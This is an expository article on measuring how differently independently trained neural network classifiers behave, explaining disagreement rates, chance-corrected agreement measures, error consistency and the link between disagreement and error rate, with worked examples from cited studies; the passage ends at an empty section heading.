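# Measuring functional diversity between independently trained neural networks: prediction disagreement, logit correlation and ensembling gains

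## The question, and three ways to compare two trained networks

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Engineers train it by starting with a large set of random numbers, called weights, and adjusting them over many passes through labeled examples until the outputs match the labels. Because the starting weights and some later choices in training are random, two runs produce different networks. These networks usually reach almost the same accuracy but classify some inputs differently.

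Functional diversity is how much two networks differ in their answers, whatever their weights look like. Three simple measures are how often the networks choose different categories, how strongly their scores correlate, and how much averaging their outputs improves accuracy. All three help show whether the second network is redundant or has learned something different from the first.

### From an input to an answer

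A classifier computes one score per class for each input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, treats the whole network as a function from inputs to these scores, so the outputs for N inputs and C classes form a table with N rows and C columns.

The raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To read logits as probabilities, one applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

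$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for ship. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The top prediction, or argmax, is the class with the highest score, here cat. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so logits and probabilities give the same top prediction. The error rate is the share of test examples (inputs kept out of training) on which the top prediction is wrong. A language model works the same way but has many more classes, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

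### Where chance enters training

A computer generates random numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists five sources of randomness in training, including the initial weights and the order in which training goes through the examples in small batches. Two others are data augmentation, which alters each image at random, for example by cropping or flipping it, and dropout, which some recipes use to switch off random parts of the network during training.

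The last source of randomness is low-level software such as cuDNN, a library that runs neural network operations on graphics chips. Such software gives slightly different results from one run to the next because that makes it faster. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, a single operation's output changed by 0.003%. This randomness has no seed, so a user can only turn it off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

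Independent runs are trainings of one recipe that share none of this randomness, or that differ in one stated source of it.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two networks that each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 test images both have 90% accuracy, whether or not they make the same mistakes. Their answers are identical if they make the same mistakes on the same images, but differ on 2,000 images if their mistakes don't overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example: two models with 50% accuracy may fail on completely different halves of a test.

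Medical imaging networks can be similarly accurate and still disagree on individual cases. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on medical scans and blood cell images. For each pairing of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of a new final layer, 1,000 networks in total in the main experiment. Their statistical test distinguished only two of the 1,000 from the most accurate copy in the same group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one blood cell setting to 50% in one breast ultrasound setting.

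Those shares are higher than any disagreement rate between two networks would be, because fifty copies have many more chances than two to disagree at least once. Accuracies that are "statistically indistinguishable" can also differ widely when test sets are small. In one ultrasound group, they spread over as much as 16 points. Still, a patient in the ultrasound setting could get a different diagnosis because of the random seed.

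Tighter matching does not remove the effect. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits from identical starting weights. The two members of a pair learned two groups of digits in opposite order and then went through the same final training. In 16 of 20 pairs the accuracies came within 0.2 points of each other, and those pairs still gave different answers on about 3.1% of images. (The difference between the networks here is the order of tasks, not the seed.)

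### Why the weights are a poor guide

It would be natural to compare the two networks' weights directly. The trouble is that very different weights can compute exactly the same function. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where each term is one hidden unit, with incoming weights w, a bias b, outgoing weights a and a fixed nonlinear function σ. The order of terms in a sum does not matter. So one can shuffle the hidden units, carrying each unit's weights along with it, and get a different list of weights with the same output for every input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out this symmetry next to another. When σ is the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, one can double a unit's incoming weights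 and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and again change nothing.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out the shuffling symmetry in 1990. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted the equivalent copies of a network that this symmetry creates. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 possible orderings, so a network with three such layers has about 10^3498. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the count is 10^55109. Only the random seed determines which copy a training run reaches.

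Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured the angle between the weights of image classifiers trained from different starting points and found them essentially at right angles, as two random directions would be. The angle alone is weak evidence that the networks compute different functions, because a copy of one network with its hidden units shuffled can have weights at just as wide an angle to the original's. The networks' predictions showed that they had learned different functions. *Deep Ensembles* also reports that variants sampled around one trained network often had weights far from it but made nearly the same predictions.

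A shuffled copy of a network agrees with the original on every input. Shuffling therefore explains why comparing weights is misleading, but not why two runs give different answers. If two runs disagree on any input, training produced two different functions.

Comparing the activity of the hidden units is difficult for a similar reason. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that in a two-layer linear network one can apply any reversible linear transformation to the hidden layer and undo it in the next layer, which changes the hidden activity but not the output. One can, however, compare the two output tables entry by entry because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, the column for "cat" means cat in both networks.

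### Who needs to know whether the second run is a copy

Interpretability researchers often study a single trained network to find the components behind a behavior. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies carrying such a finding over to another network. He tried the easiest case, nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier tokens, and in every model he looked for heads that concentrate on the immediately preceding one. These heads consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps across seeds, but their position in the network varied much more. A claim that such heads exist and form early would therefore carry over to another seed, while a claim about a particular layer might not.

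*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports results on the smallest Pythia model which suggest that one capability can rest on different mechanisms even when architecture and training text are the same. The tools used to study mechanisms can also vary with their own random seeds. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activity into readable features, and according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of those features reappear when the autoencoder's seed changes.

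Klabunde and colleagues argue that if two networks answer differently, their internal activity must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the networks are alike internally, because the networks may compute the same answers in different ways, or the test inputs may be easy.

Functional diversity matters more immediately to people who build ensembles, which are predictors that combine several models, usually by averaging their outputs. Averaging a network with an exact copy of itself doubles the computation without changing any answer, so an ensemble helps only if its members differ. Fort and colleagues report that training from different random starting weights makes them differ enough in practice, and that giving each member its own resampled training data can even hurt. Lockfisch and colleagues use the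 ensemble's answer when its members agree and refer the case to a doctor when they don't. This cannot catch images that every member gets wrong in the same way.

Shared mistakes matter even more when one model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself, so the judges in this study overrated models weaker than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more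 capable. Both studies mostly compared models that differ in size, architecture or developer. Two runs of the same recipe have far more in common, so a second seed probably wouldn't make a better checker than a different company's model.

### One hundred copies, and a typical pair

A comparison of just two networks could be a fluke. Summers and Dinneen therefore train 100 copies for each condition. To study one source of randomness, they fix the seeds of all the others, turn off the variation in cuDNN, and change only the seed in question. They did this for initial weights, data order, augmentation and cuDNN, and for three combinations of sources, which comes to 700 networks. A hundred copies make 4,950 pairs, and they average each measure over all the pairs in a condition:

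- The disagreement rate is the share of test examples on which the two networks' top predictions differ.
- The logit correlation shows how closely two long lists match in rank order, where each list holds one network's logits for every test example and every class.
- The ensemble gain is the improvement in accuracy when one averages the two networks' outputs, compared with the mean accuracy of the two on their own.

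The disagreement rate is the easiest measure to interpret, but it uses only each network's top prediction. Summers and Dinneen acknowledge that they chose an arbitrary value for the fixed seeds and that another value could shift the results slightly. They tried a few others, and their general conclusions held.

Their main test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. The network is a ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. It reaches 90.0% accuracy after 500 passes through the training images. The table compares a typical pair of these networks that differ only in their initial weights with the values two identical networks would have.

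| | Typical ResNet-14 pair | Two identical networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each network | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Disagreement rate | 10.7% | 0% |
| Logit correlation | 0.87 | 1 |
| Ensemble gain | 1.8 points | 0 points |

These figures are averages, so a single pair may not match all of them, but they serve as a running example. Each network gets about 1,000 images wrong, and the two give different answers on about 1,070, when the most they could differ on is about 2,000. Averaging their outputs gets about 180 more images right than one network alone, which removes nearly a fifth of the errors.

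So the second run does not simply duplicate the first. Measuring how different it is takes more work, because the disagreement rate depends heavily on accuracy. A rate of 10.7% would be impossible for two networks that each misclassify 2% of images, and low for two that each misclassify 40%.

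## Prediction disagreement and its correction for accuracy

Written as a formula, the disagreement rate on N test examples is:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_1(x_i)\neq \hat y_2(x_i)\right]$$

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two networks' top predictions, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so one can measure disagreement on unlabeled data. Klabunde and colleagues list other names for the same quantity, including churn, jitter and Hamming prediction difference. The word "churn" fits systems that engineers retrain regularly. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2022) gives the example of a service whose recommendations to a user change after retraining although the user has not changed.

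### The range that accuracy allows

Write e₁ and e₂ for the two error rates. An example has only one correct label, so whenever two networks give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreements therefore cannot outnumber the errors of both networks together, which Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, state as a lemma. A lower limit comes from the gap in accuracy. If one network errs on 12% of images and the other on 5%, then on at least 7% of images the weaker network is wrong while the stronger one is right, and their answers differ there. Together:

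$$|e_1-e_2|\;\le\; d\;\le\;\min(e_1+e_2,\,1)$$

For the running pair the range is 0% to 20%.

Real networks can reach the lower end of the possible range of disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained five copies of a ResNet-32 on a CPU, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The copies had 91.76% accuracy and zero disagreement. Two networks reach the upper end only if they are never both wrong on the same image.

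### What independent errors would give

Two unrelated networks would sometimes err on the same image by coincidence, so the upper limit is a poor picture of "unrelated". In an appendix, Fort and colleagues derive the disagreement rate for two networks whose errors are independent. Let the accuracies be a₁ and a₂ and the number of classes C. The networks differ if exactly one is right, which happens with probability a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂. They also differ if both are wrong and choose different wrong labels. Once one network has chosen one of the C − 1 wrong labels, C − 2 of the C − 1 labels open to the other are different from it. So:

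$$d_{\text{ind}} = a_1(1-a_2)+(1-a_1)a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

If their errors were independent, the two networks in the running example would disagree on 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 8/9, or 18.9%, of images. The observed 10.7% is a little over half of that. Two ten-class networks with 40% error would disagree on about 62% of images under the same assumption.

The formula treats every image as equally hard, but some images, such as a blurry photograph of a distant animal, are hard for any network. Two networks with nothing in common except competence would therefore still share some errors, so the gap between 10.7% and 18.9% does not measure the share of the second network that is "copied". Fort and colleagues note that even their independently trained networks fall short of the independence value.

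### Dividing by the error rate

The easiest correction is to divide the disagreement rate by the error rate. Fort and colleagues divide by the error rate of one of the two networks, and as Klabunde and colleagues point out, the result then depends on which network one picks. Dividing by the average error rate avoids this:

$$\text{disagreement-error ratio}=\frac{d}{(e_1+e_2)/2}$$

The running pair has a ratio of 1.07. Identical networks have a ratio of 0, and two networks with equal error rates of at most 50% can reach 2. If the errors are independent and both error rates are e, the ratio is 2 − eC/(C − 1). That is 1.89 for the running pair but only 1.56 for ten-class networks with 40% error, so dividing by the error rate removes most, but not all, of the effect of accuracy.

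Klabunde and Lemmerich use both bounds. Their min-max normalized disagreement is the position of the observed rate between the lowest and highest values that the accuracies allow:

$$d_{\text{norm}}=\frac{d-|e_1-e_2|}{\min(e_1+e_2,1)-|e_1-e_2|}$$

For the running pair, normalized disagreement is 0.107/0.20, or about 0.54. When two networks have the same error rate (up to 50%), it is half the disagreement-error ratio and adds no information, but it becomes useful when accuracies differ. Suppose the networks with 12% and 5% error disagree on 8% of images. Their disagreement-error ratio is 0.94, close to that of the running pair, but their normalized disagreement is only 0.10 because the accuracy gap alone makes 7 of the 8 points of disagreement unavoidable.

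Klabunde and Lemmerich applied the measure to graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They trained 50 copies of two architectures on each of seven datasets, changing only the starting weights. On the citation dataset CiteSeer, one architecture had 69% accuracy and 10.3% disagreement, nearly the same disagreement as the ResNet pair. But its normalized disagreement was 0.15, against 0.54 for the ResNets, because networks that make so many errors could disagree far more often. All average normalized disagreements in the study were below 0.25.

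### Cohen's kappa

Other corrections start from agreement and subtract what chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing two human raters. Write p_o = 1 − d for the observed agreement, and let q₁(c) and q₂(c) be the shares of examples that each network assigns to class c. Then:

$$p_e=\sum_{c} q_1(c)\,q_2(c),\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=1-\frac{d}{1-p_e}$$

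CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. If each network's predictions are also spread evenly across the classes, p_e is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the pair in the running example has a kappa of 1 − 0.107/0.9, or about 0.88.

Cohen's kappa is high for any two accurate classifiers, even if they are not near-duplicates, because its chance baseline assumes raters who assign labels at the usual frequencies without looking at the images. Two 90% accurate networks with independent errors would have a kappa of 0.79, and two that never erred on the same image would still have 0.78. At this accuracy, kappa therefore ranges only from 0.78 for maximum disagreement to 1 for identical predictions. Goel and colleagues accordingly list Cohen's kappa among the measures that do not adjust for accuracy.

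Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one classifier copies the other's answer with probability p and otherwise draws a label at random from the same class frequencies, kappa equals p. Under this model, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the second ResNet copies the first on 88% of images and guesses on the other 12%. Such a copier would be only 80.5% accurate, whereas the real second network is 90.0% accurate. Fort and colleagues' formula for a network whose labels flip at random on 10.7% of images also gives 80.5%. The second run therefore corrects about as many of the first run's errors as it introduces, which a noisy copy would not do.

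### Error consistency and the joint error rate

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a chance correction that does use accuracy. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people find the same pictures hard, so they recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. Let c_obs be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. With independent errors this share would be:

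$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Error consistency puts these two numbers into Cohen's formula:

$$\kappa_{\text{err}}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two classifiers err on exactly the same images. For the example pair, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. However, the disagreement rate does not determine c_obs.

Two networks can disagree because one is right and the other wrong, or because both are wrong in different ways. Error consistency treats the latter case as a match. Let J be the joint error rate, the share of examples that both networks get wrong, and let s be the share that both get wrong with different answers. The first network errs alone on e₁ − J of the examples and the second on e₂ − J, so:

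$$d=(e_1-J)+(e_2-J)+s\quad\Longrightarrow\quad J=\frac{e_1+e_2-d+s}{2}$$

The published figures for the running pair don't include s, which can be anything from 0 to J. If the two networks always choose the same wrong answer when both err, s is 0 and J is (20 − 10.7)/2 = 4.65%. If they always choose different wrong answers, s equals J and J is 20 − 10.7 = 9.3%. Independent errors would give a J of 1%, so the two ResNets err together at least four and a half times as often as independence predicts.

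When both error rates equal e, error consistency simplifies to

$$\kappa_{\text{err}}=\frac{J-e^2}{e-e^2}$$

which for the running pair is (J − 0.01)/0.09. A joint error rate of 4.65% gives 0.41, and 9.3% gives 0.92. The range is so wide because J is uncertain by 4.65 points, while the whole distance from independent errors to complete overlap is only 9 points. In a two-class problem this difficulty disappears: there is only one wrong answer, s is always 0, and the disagreement rate fixes the joint error rate exactly.

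For comparison, Geirhos and colleagues report an average error consistency of 0.33 between people on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The highest value they found between two image classifiers was 0.79. Their images were deliberately unusual, so the comparison is loose, but a range of 0.41 to 0.92 is clearly too wide to show much about how similar the two ResNets' errors are.

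The table shows the running pair between the extremes for each measure. All columns assume 10% error for each network, ten classes and balanced predictions.

| | Identical networks | Running pair | Independent errors | Never both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 10.7% | 18.9% | 20% |
| Disagreement-error ratio | 0 | 1.07 | 1.89 | 2 |
| Min-max normalized disagreement | 0 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1 |
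| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Joint error rate | 10% | 4.65% to 9.3% | 1% | 0% |
| Error consistency | 1 | 0.41 to 0.92 | 0 | −0.11 |

### Narrowing the range with real pairs

Bhojanapalli and colleagues publish enough detail to work out the joint error rate for other networks. They trained ten copies for each of five image datasets and report disagreement separately for images a network classifies correctly and images it misclassifies. For a ResNet-56 with 93.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a second copy gives a different answer on 2.62% of the correctly classified images and 53.82% of the misclassified ones.

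If the first network is right and the second differs, the second must be wrong. This happens on 0.9397 × 2.62%, or 2.46%, of all images. Because the networks have the same accuracy, each is wrong alone on 2.46% of images. Each is wrong on 6.03% in total, so both are wrong on the remaining 3.57%. The first network is wrong and the second differs on 0.0603 × 53.82%, or 3.25%, of all images. This includes the 2.46% where the second is right, which leaves about 0.8% where the two give different wrong answers, or 22% of their joint errors.

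The same arithmetic gives error consistency, which for equally accurate networks is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement on correctly classified images to the error rate, here 1 − 2.62/6.03 = 0.57. The next table gives this value for all five datasets, calculated from the averages that Bhojanapalli and colleagues report. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, SVHN has photographs of house-number digits, ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and iNaturalist has photographs of species.

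| Dataset | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Disagreement-error ratio | Joint error rate | Joint errors with different answers | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 | 3.6% | 22% | 0.57 |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 1.11 | 7.7% | 51% | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 1.00 | 18.4% | 55% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 | 19.5% | 32% | 0.76 |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 | 33.3% | 46% | 0.76 |

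The networks in the CIFAR-100 pair disagree on about 27% of images, as do those in the iNaturalist pair. But the iNaturalist networks make many more errors and share a larger fraction of them, so they are the more redundant pair by either correction. Cohen's kappa can have the opposite problem, showing a difference between pairs with the same error consistency. With balanced predictions, kappa would be much higher for the CIFAR-10 pair (0.94) than for the CIFAR-100 pair (0.73), although error consistency is 0.57 for both.

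If the running pair resembles the ResNet-56 networks, which classify the same dataset, its two networks give different wrong answers on about 22% of the images they both misclassify. Its joint error rate would then be about 5.2% and its error consistency about 0.47. This estimate comes from a deeper and more accurate network, but it puts the running pair near the lower end of the possible range. In Klein and colleagues' terms, it is as if the second network copied the first one's success or failure on 47% of the images and classified the rest with its usual 90% accuracy.

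Error consistency also depends on how closely the two networks' accuracies match. Networks with 90% and 70% accuracy cannot have an error consistency above 0.41, even if the better network errs only where the weaker one does. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is always 0 when exactly one classifier is perfect, and they recommend comparing classifiers of similar accuracy. Independent runs of one recipe usually meet this condition. For example, the accuracies of Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14 copies have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

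### What the top prediction hides

All the measures so far use only each network's top prediction, which can change because of a tiny difference in the scores. Goel and colleagues give an example with two classes. If one network assigns them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49, the disagreement rate counts this as a full disagreement, even though their outputs are almost identical. If one network assigns 0.99 and 0.01 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49, they count as agreeing, even though the first is nearly certain and the second is close to undecided.

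Bhojanapalli and colleagues asked whether disagreement between runs is mostly an artifact of such near-ties. Their surrogate churn divides each network's probabilities by its largest one, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the summed absolute difference between the networks:

$$\text{SChurn}_\alpha=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\left|\left(\frac{p_1(c\mid x_i)}{\max_k p_1(k\mid x_i)}\right)^{\alpha}-\left(\frac{p_2(c\mid x_i)}{\max_k p_2(k\mid x_i)}\right)^{\alpha}\right|$$

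As α grows, every probability except the largest shrinks toward zero, and the measure becomes the ordinary disagreement rate. With α = 1, the 0.49/0.51 pair scores about 0.04 instead of 1, and the 0.99/0.51 pair about 0.48 instead of 0.

On CIFAR-10 the surrogate churn between ResNet-56 runs was 6.4%, slightly above the 5.7% disagreement rate. On ImageNet it was 35%, more than twice the disagreement rate. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that near-ties alone do not explain the disagreement. The networks' probabilities do change considerably between runs, but surrogate churn also includes changes in confidence on images where the top prediction stays the same, so one cannot tell from a high total how many of the disagreements were near-ties. A more direct test would measure the gap between the top two probabilities on the images where the predictions differ.

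By contrast, Klabunde and Lemmerich found that the predicted probabilities of graph neural networks did not differ much between runs. The contrast is partly due to their measure, the average absolute difference in probability per class. With ten classes, a switch from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another gives a value of only 0.2 for that input, because the other eight classes stay at zero. CAPA, a similarity measure that Goel and colleagues designed for language models, uses the full probabilities, corrects for accuracy, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

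### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images would give a slightly different disagreement rate. Each image either produces a disagreement or does not, so the standard error for one pair is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.107\times 0.893}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.003$$

The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a single pair with a measured disagreement of 10.7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 10.1% to 11.3%. Summers and Dinneen average over 4,950 pairs, which averages out differences between runs but doesn't remove the sampling error from the test set, because every pair classifies the same 10,000 images.

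Error consistency is noisier, particularly with the small samples of experiments on people. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 images. They suggest computing intervals by bootstrapping: drawing images from the test set at random with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating this many times. For the pair in the running example, an error consistency of about 0.47 would have a standard error of about 0.015 on 10,000 images. The main uncertainty there is the unknown share of different wrong answers, which a larger test set would not reduce.

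### More than two networks

The average pairwise disagreement of a group of networks does not determine how often they all give the same answer. For example, suppose each pair among three networks disagrees on 10% of images. All three agree on 90% of images if their answers all differ whenever any two do, but on 85% if exactly one network differs from the other two each time.

Ambiguity measures this directly, as the share of examples on which at least two networks in the group give different answers. The figures of 1.2% to 50% for groups of 50 medical classifiers are ambiguity values. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), ambiguity is the share of cases left without a prediction if one declines to predict wherever a competing model conflicts. The complement of ambiguity is the stable core, the share of examples that get the same answer from every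 network. *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020) uses it to compare repeated trainings of the same classifier. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a looser version that requires only a fixed proportion of the networks, such as 90%, to agree.

Discrepancy is the largest disagreement rate between any two models in the group. It can be far below ambiguity, because different models may conflict on different examples. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) shows this with data on rearrest after release. Among linear classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, one alternative changed the prediction for 17% of people relative to a baseline model, while 44% of people could receive a conflicting prediction from at least one of the alternatives. The study searched for the models that conflicted most, so its figures are closer to a worst case than to what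 a few retrainings with different random seeds would produce.

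## Why two runs disagree about as often as one of them errs

The networks in the running pair disagree on 10.7% of images, and each errs on 10.0%. Two networks with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of images. The match may not be a coincidence, because the two rates are also close for the networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, though not for those trained on ImageNet and iNaturalist.

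### Networks trained on separate data

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, described the pattern for interpolating classifiers, which get every training example right. They trained the same architecture in the same way on two training sets with no images in common, then compared how often the two networks agreed on test images with how often one of them was right. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, agreement stayed close to accuracy even when they changed the number of training images to make the networks better or worse. The same held approximately for kernel classifiers, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, and for decision trees on 92 small tasks.

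Two networks with 50% accuracy on ten classes agree on about 50% of images. This is odd because they would agree on only about 28% if their errors were independent, and might agree on 80% if training pushed both toward the same predictions.

Nakkiran and Bansal propose that an interpolating classifier's predictions on new data are distributed much like its training labels. In one experiment, they sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labeled 30% of the training cats as objects. The trained network then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and classified the other animals normally. If a network's predictions resemble a fresh set of labels in this way, comparing network A with network B is much like comparing network A with the true labels, so agreement equals accuracy. They state this as a conjecture and prove it only for classifiers that copy the label of the nearest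 training example, under extra assumptions.

### The same data and a different seed

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the disagreement rate between two networks still mostly matches the error rate of one when both learn from the same images. This is surprising because sharing training images should make the networks agree more. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, varying the width, learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation, and stopped when training accuracy reached 100%. For each configuration they trained two copies and plotted the test error of the first against the disagreement rate between them.

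The points lay close to the diagonal, where test error equals the disagreement rate. Test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the copies had separate training data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they differed only in initial weights or data order. For CIFAR-10 pairs that differed only in initial weights, R² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) was 0.98 and Kendall's tau (how consistently two lists rank the same items) was 0.86. Some of that correlation comes from the large accuracy gap between networks trained with and without augmentation. Among the augmented networks alone, R² was 0.88 and tau 0.65, and for pairs that differed in data order they were 0.74 and 0.63. So disagreement separates good training recipes from poor ones quite reliably, but it ranks recipes of similar quality less reliably.

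Jiang and colleagues also trained 100 networks per condition on 10,000 images each. The small training sets explain the high error rates in the table.

| What differs between the runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
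| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

On CIFAR-10, two networks trained on disjoint sets of images disagree only four or five percentage points more than two trained on the same images. On CIFAR-100 the difference is about ten points, and 68.1% and 59.5% are only loosely equal. Fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also showed a larger gap between disagreement and error, but the two rates matched closely again with only 2,000 training images.

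Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so someone with unlabeled images can estimate a network's error rate by training a second copy and counting how often the two disagree. In one comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the estimate from a single pair was off by about 11% of its value on average, or roughly one percentage point for a network with 10% error. Averaging over four pairs reduced this to 3.4%.

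### An explanation that fails

Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simple account in which every run classifies easy images correctly and guesses uniformly among the C classes on hard ones. A guess matches the label with probability 1/C and matches another run's guess with the same probability, so the probability of disagreement equals the probability of error on every image.

Real networks don't behave like this. The fraction of runs that misclassify an image takes many values between zero and chance level. Some images have error rates far above their disagreement rates and others far below, and the two rates match only when averaged over the whole test set.

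### Deriving the equality

Jiang and colleagues show what makes the averages match. Imagine training a very large number of runs, and let h_k(x) be the share of them that predict class k on input x. Two runs drawn at random both answer k with probability h_k(x)², so the expected disagreement on x is:

$$D(x)=1-\sum_k h_k(x)^2$$

Now let P(k|x) be the probability that the true label of x is k. For an unambiguous image this is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A random run is right if its answer and the label coincide, which gives the expected error:

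$$E(x)=1-\sum_k h_k(x)\,P(k\mid x)$$

The two formulas differ only in that the true label takes the place of the second run. Subtracting one from the other gives:

$$E(x)-D(x)=\sum_k h_k(x)\,\big[h_k(x)-P(k\mid x)\big]$$

This difference is usually not zero for a single image, but it can average to zero over all images. Each image-class pair with a share h_k(x) of, say, 0.3 contributes 0.3 times the difference between 0.3 and P(k|x). These contributions cancel if k is the true label in 30% of those pairs. If the same is true for every other value of the share, the difference averages to zero, and expected disagreement equals expected error.

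That condition is calibration, applied to the shares of runs rather than to the probabilities that a single network reports. This version pools all the classes, and Jiang and colleagues call it class-aggregated calibration. They call the result the generalization disagreement equality.

Suppose that, for each of ten photographs of a cat or a dog, 90% of runs answer "cat" and 10% answer "dog". Two runs then disagree on each photograph with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If the shares are calibrated, nine of the photographs show cats and one shows a dog. A run errs with probability 10% on each cat and 90% on the dog, so its average error is (9 × 10% + 90%)/10, which is also 18%. Disagreement is higher than error on each cat (18% against 10%) and lower on the dog (18% against 90%), but these differences cancel when averaged over the ten photographs.

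If two of the ten photographs showed dogs, the average error would rise to 26%, but disagreement would stay at 18% because the runs' answers would not change. When runs agree with one another more than their accuracy justifies, their error rate is therefore higher than their disagreement rate. The networks trained on identical data in the table show this gap, mildly on CIFAR-10 and more severely on CIFAR-100, and so do Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet networks. The ImageNet networks may also fall outside the original conjecture, because standard ImageNet training usually stops well before a network fits every training image.

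Calibration is enough to make the disagreement rate equal the error rate, but it isn't necessary, because miscalibration in opposite directions can cancel. Jiang and colleagues give a two-class example. On half of the inputs 10% of runs choose the first class, and on the other half 20% do, so the disagreement rate is 25%. If the first class is correct for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the shares are miscalibrated on both halves, yet the error rate is also 25%.

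### How good the explanation is

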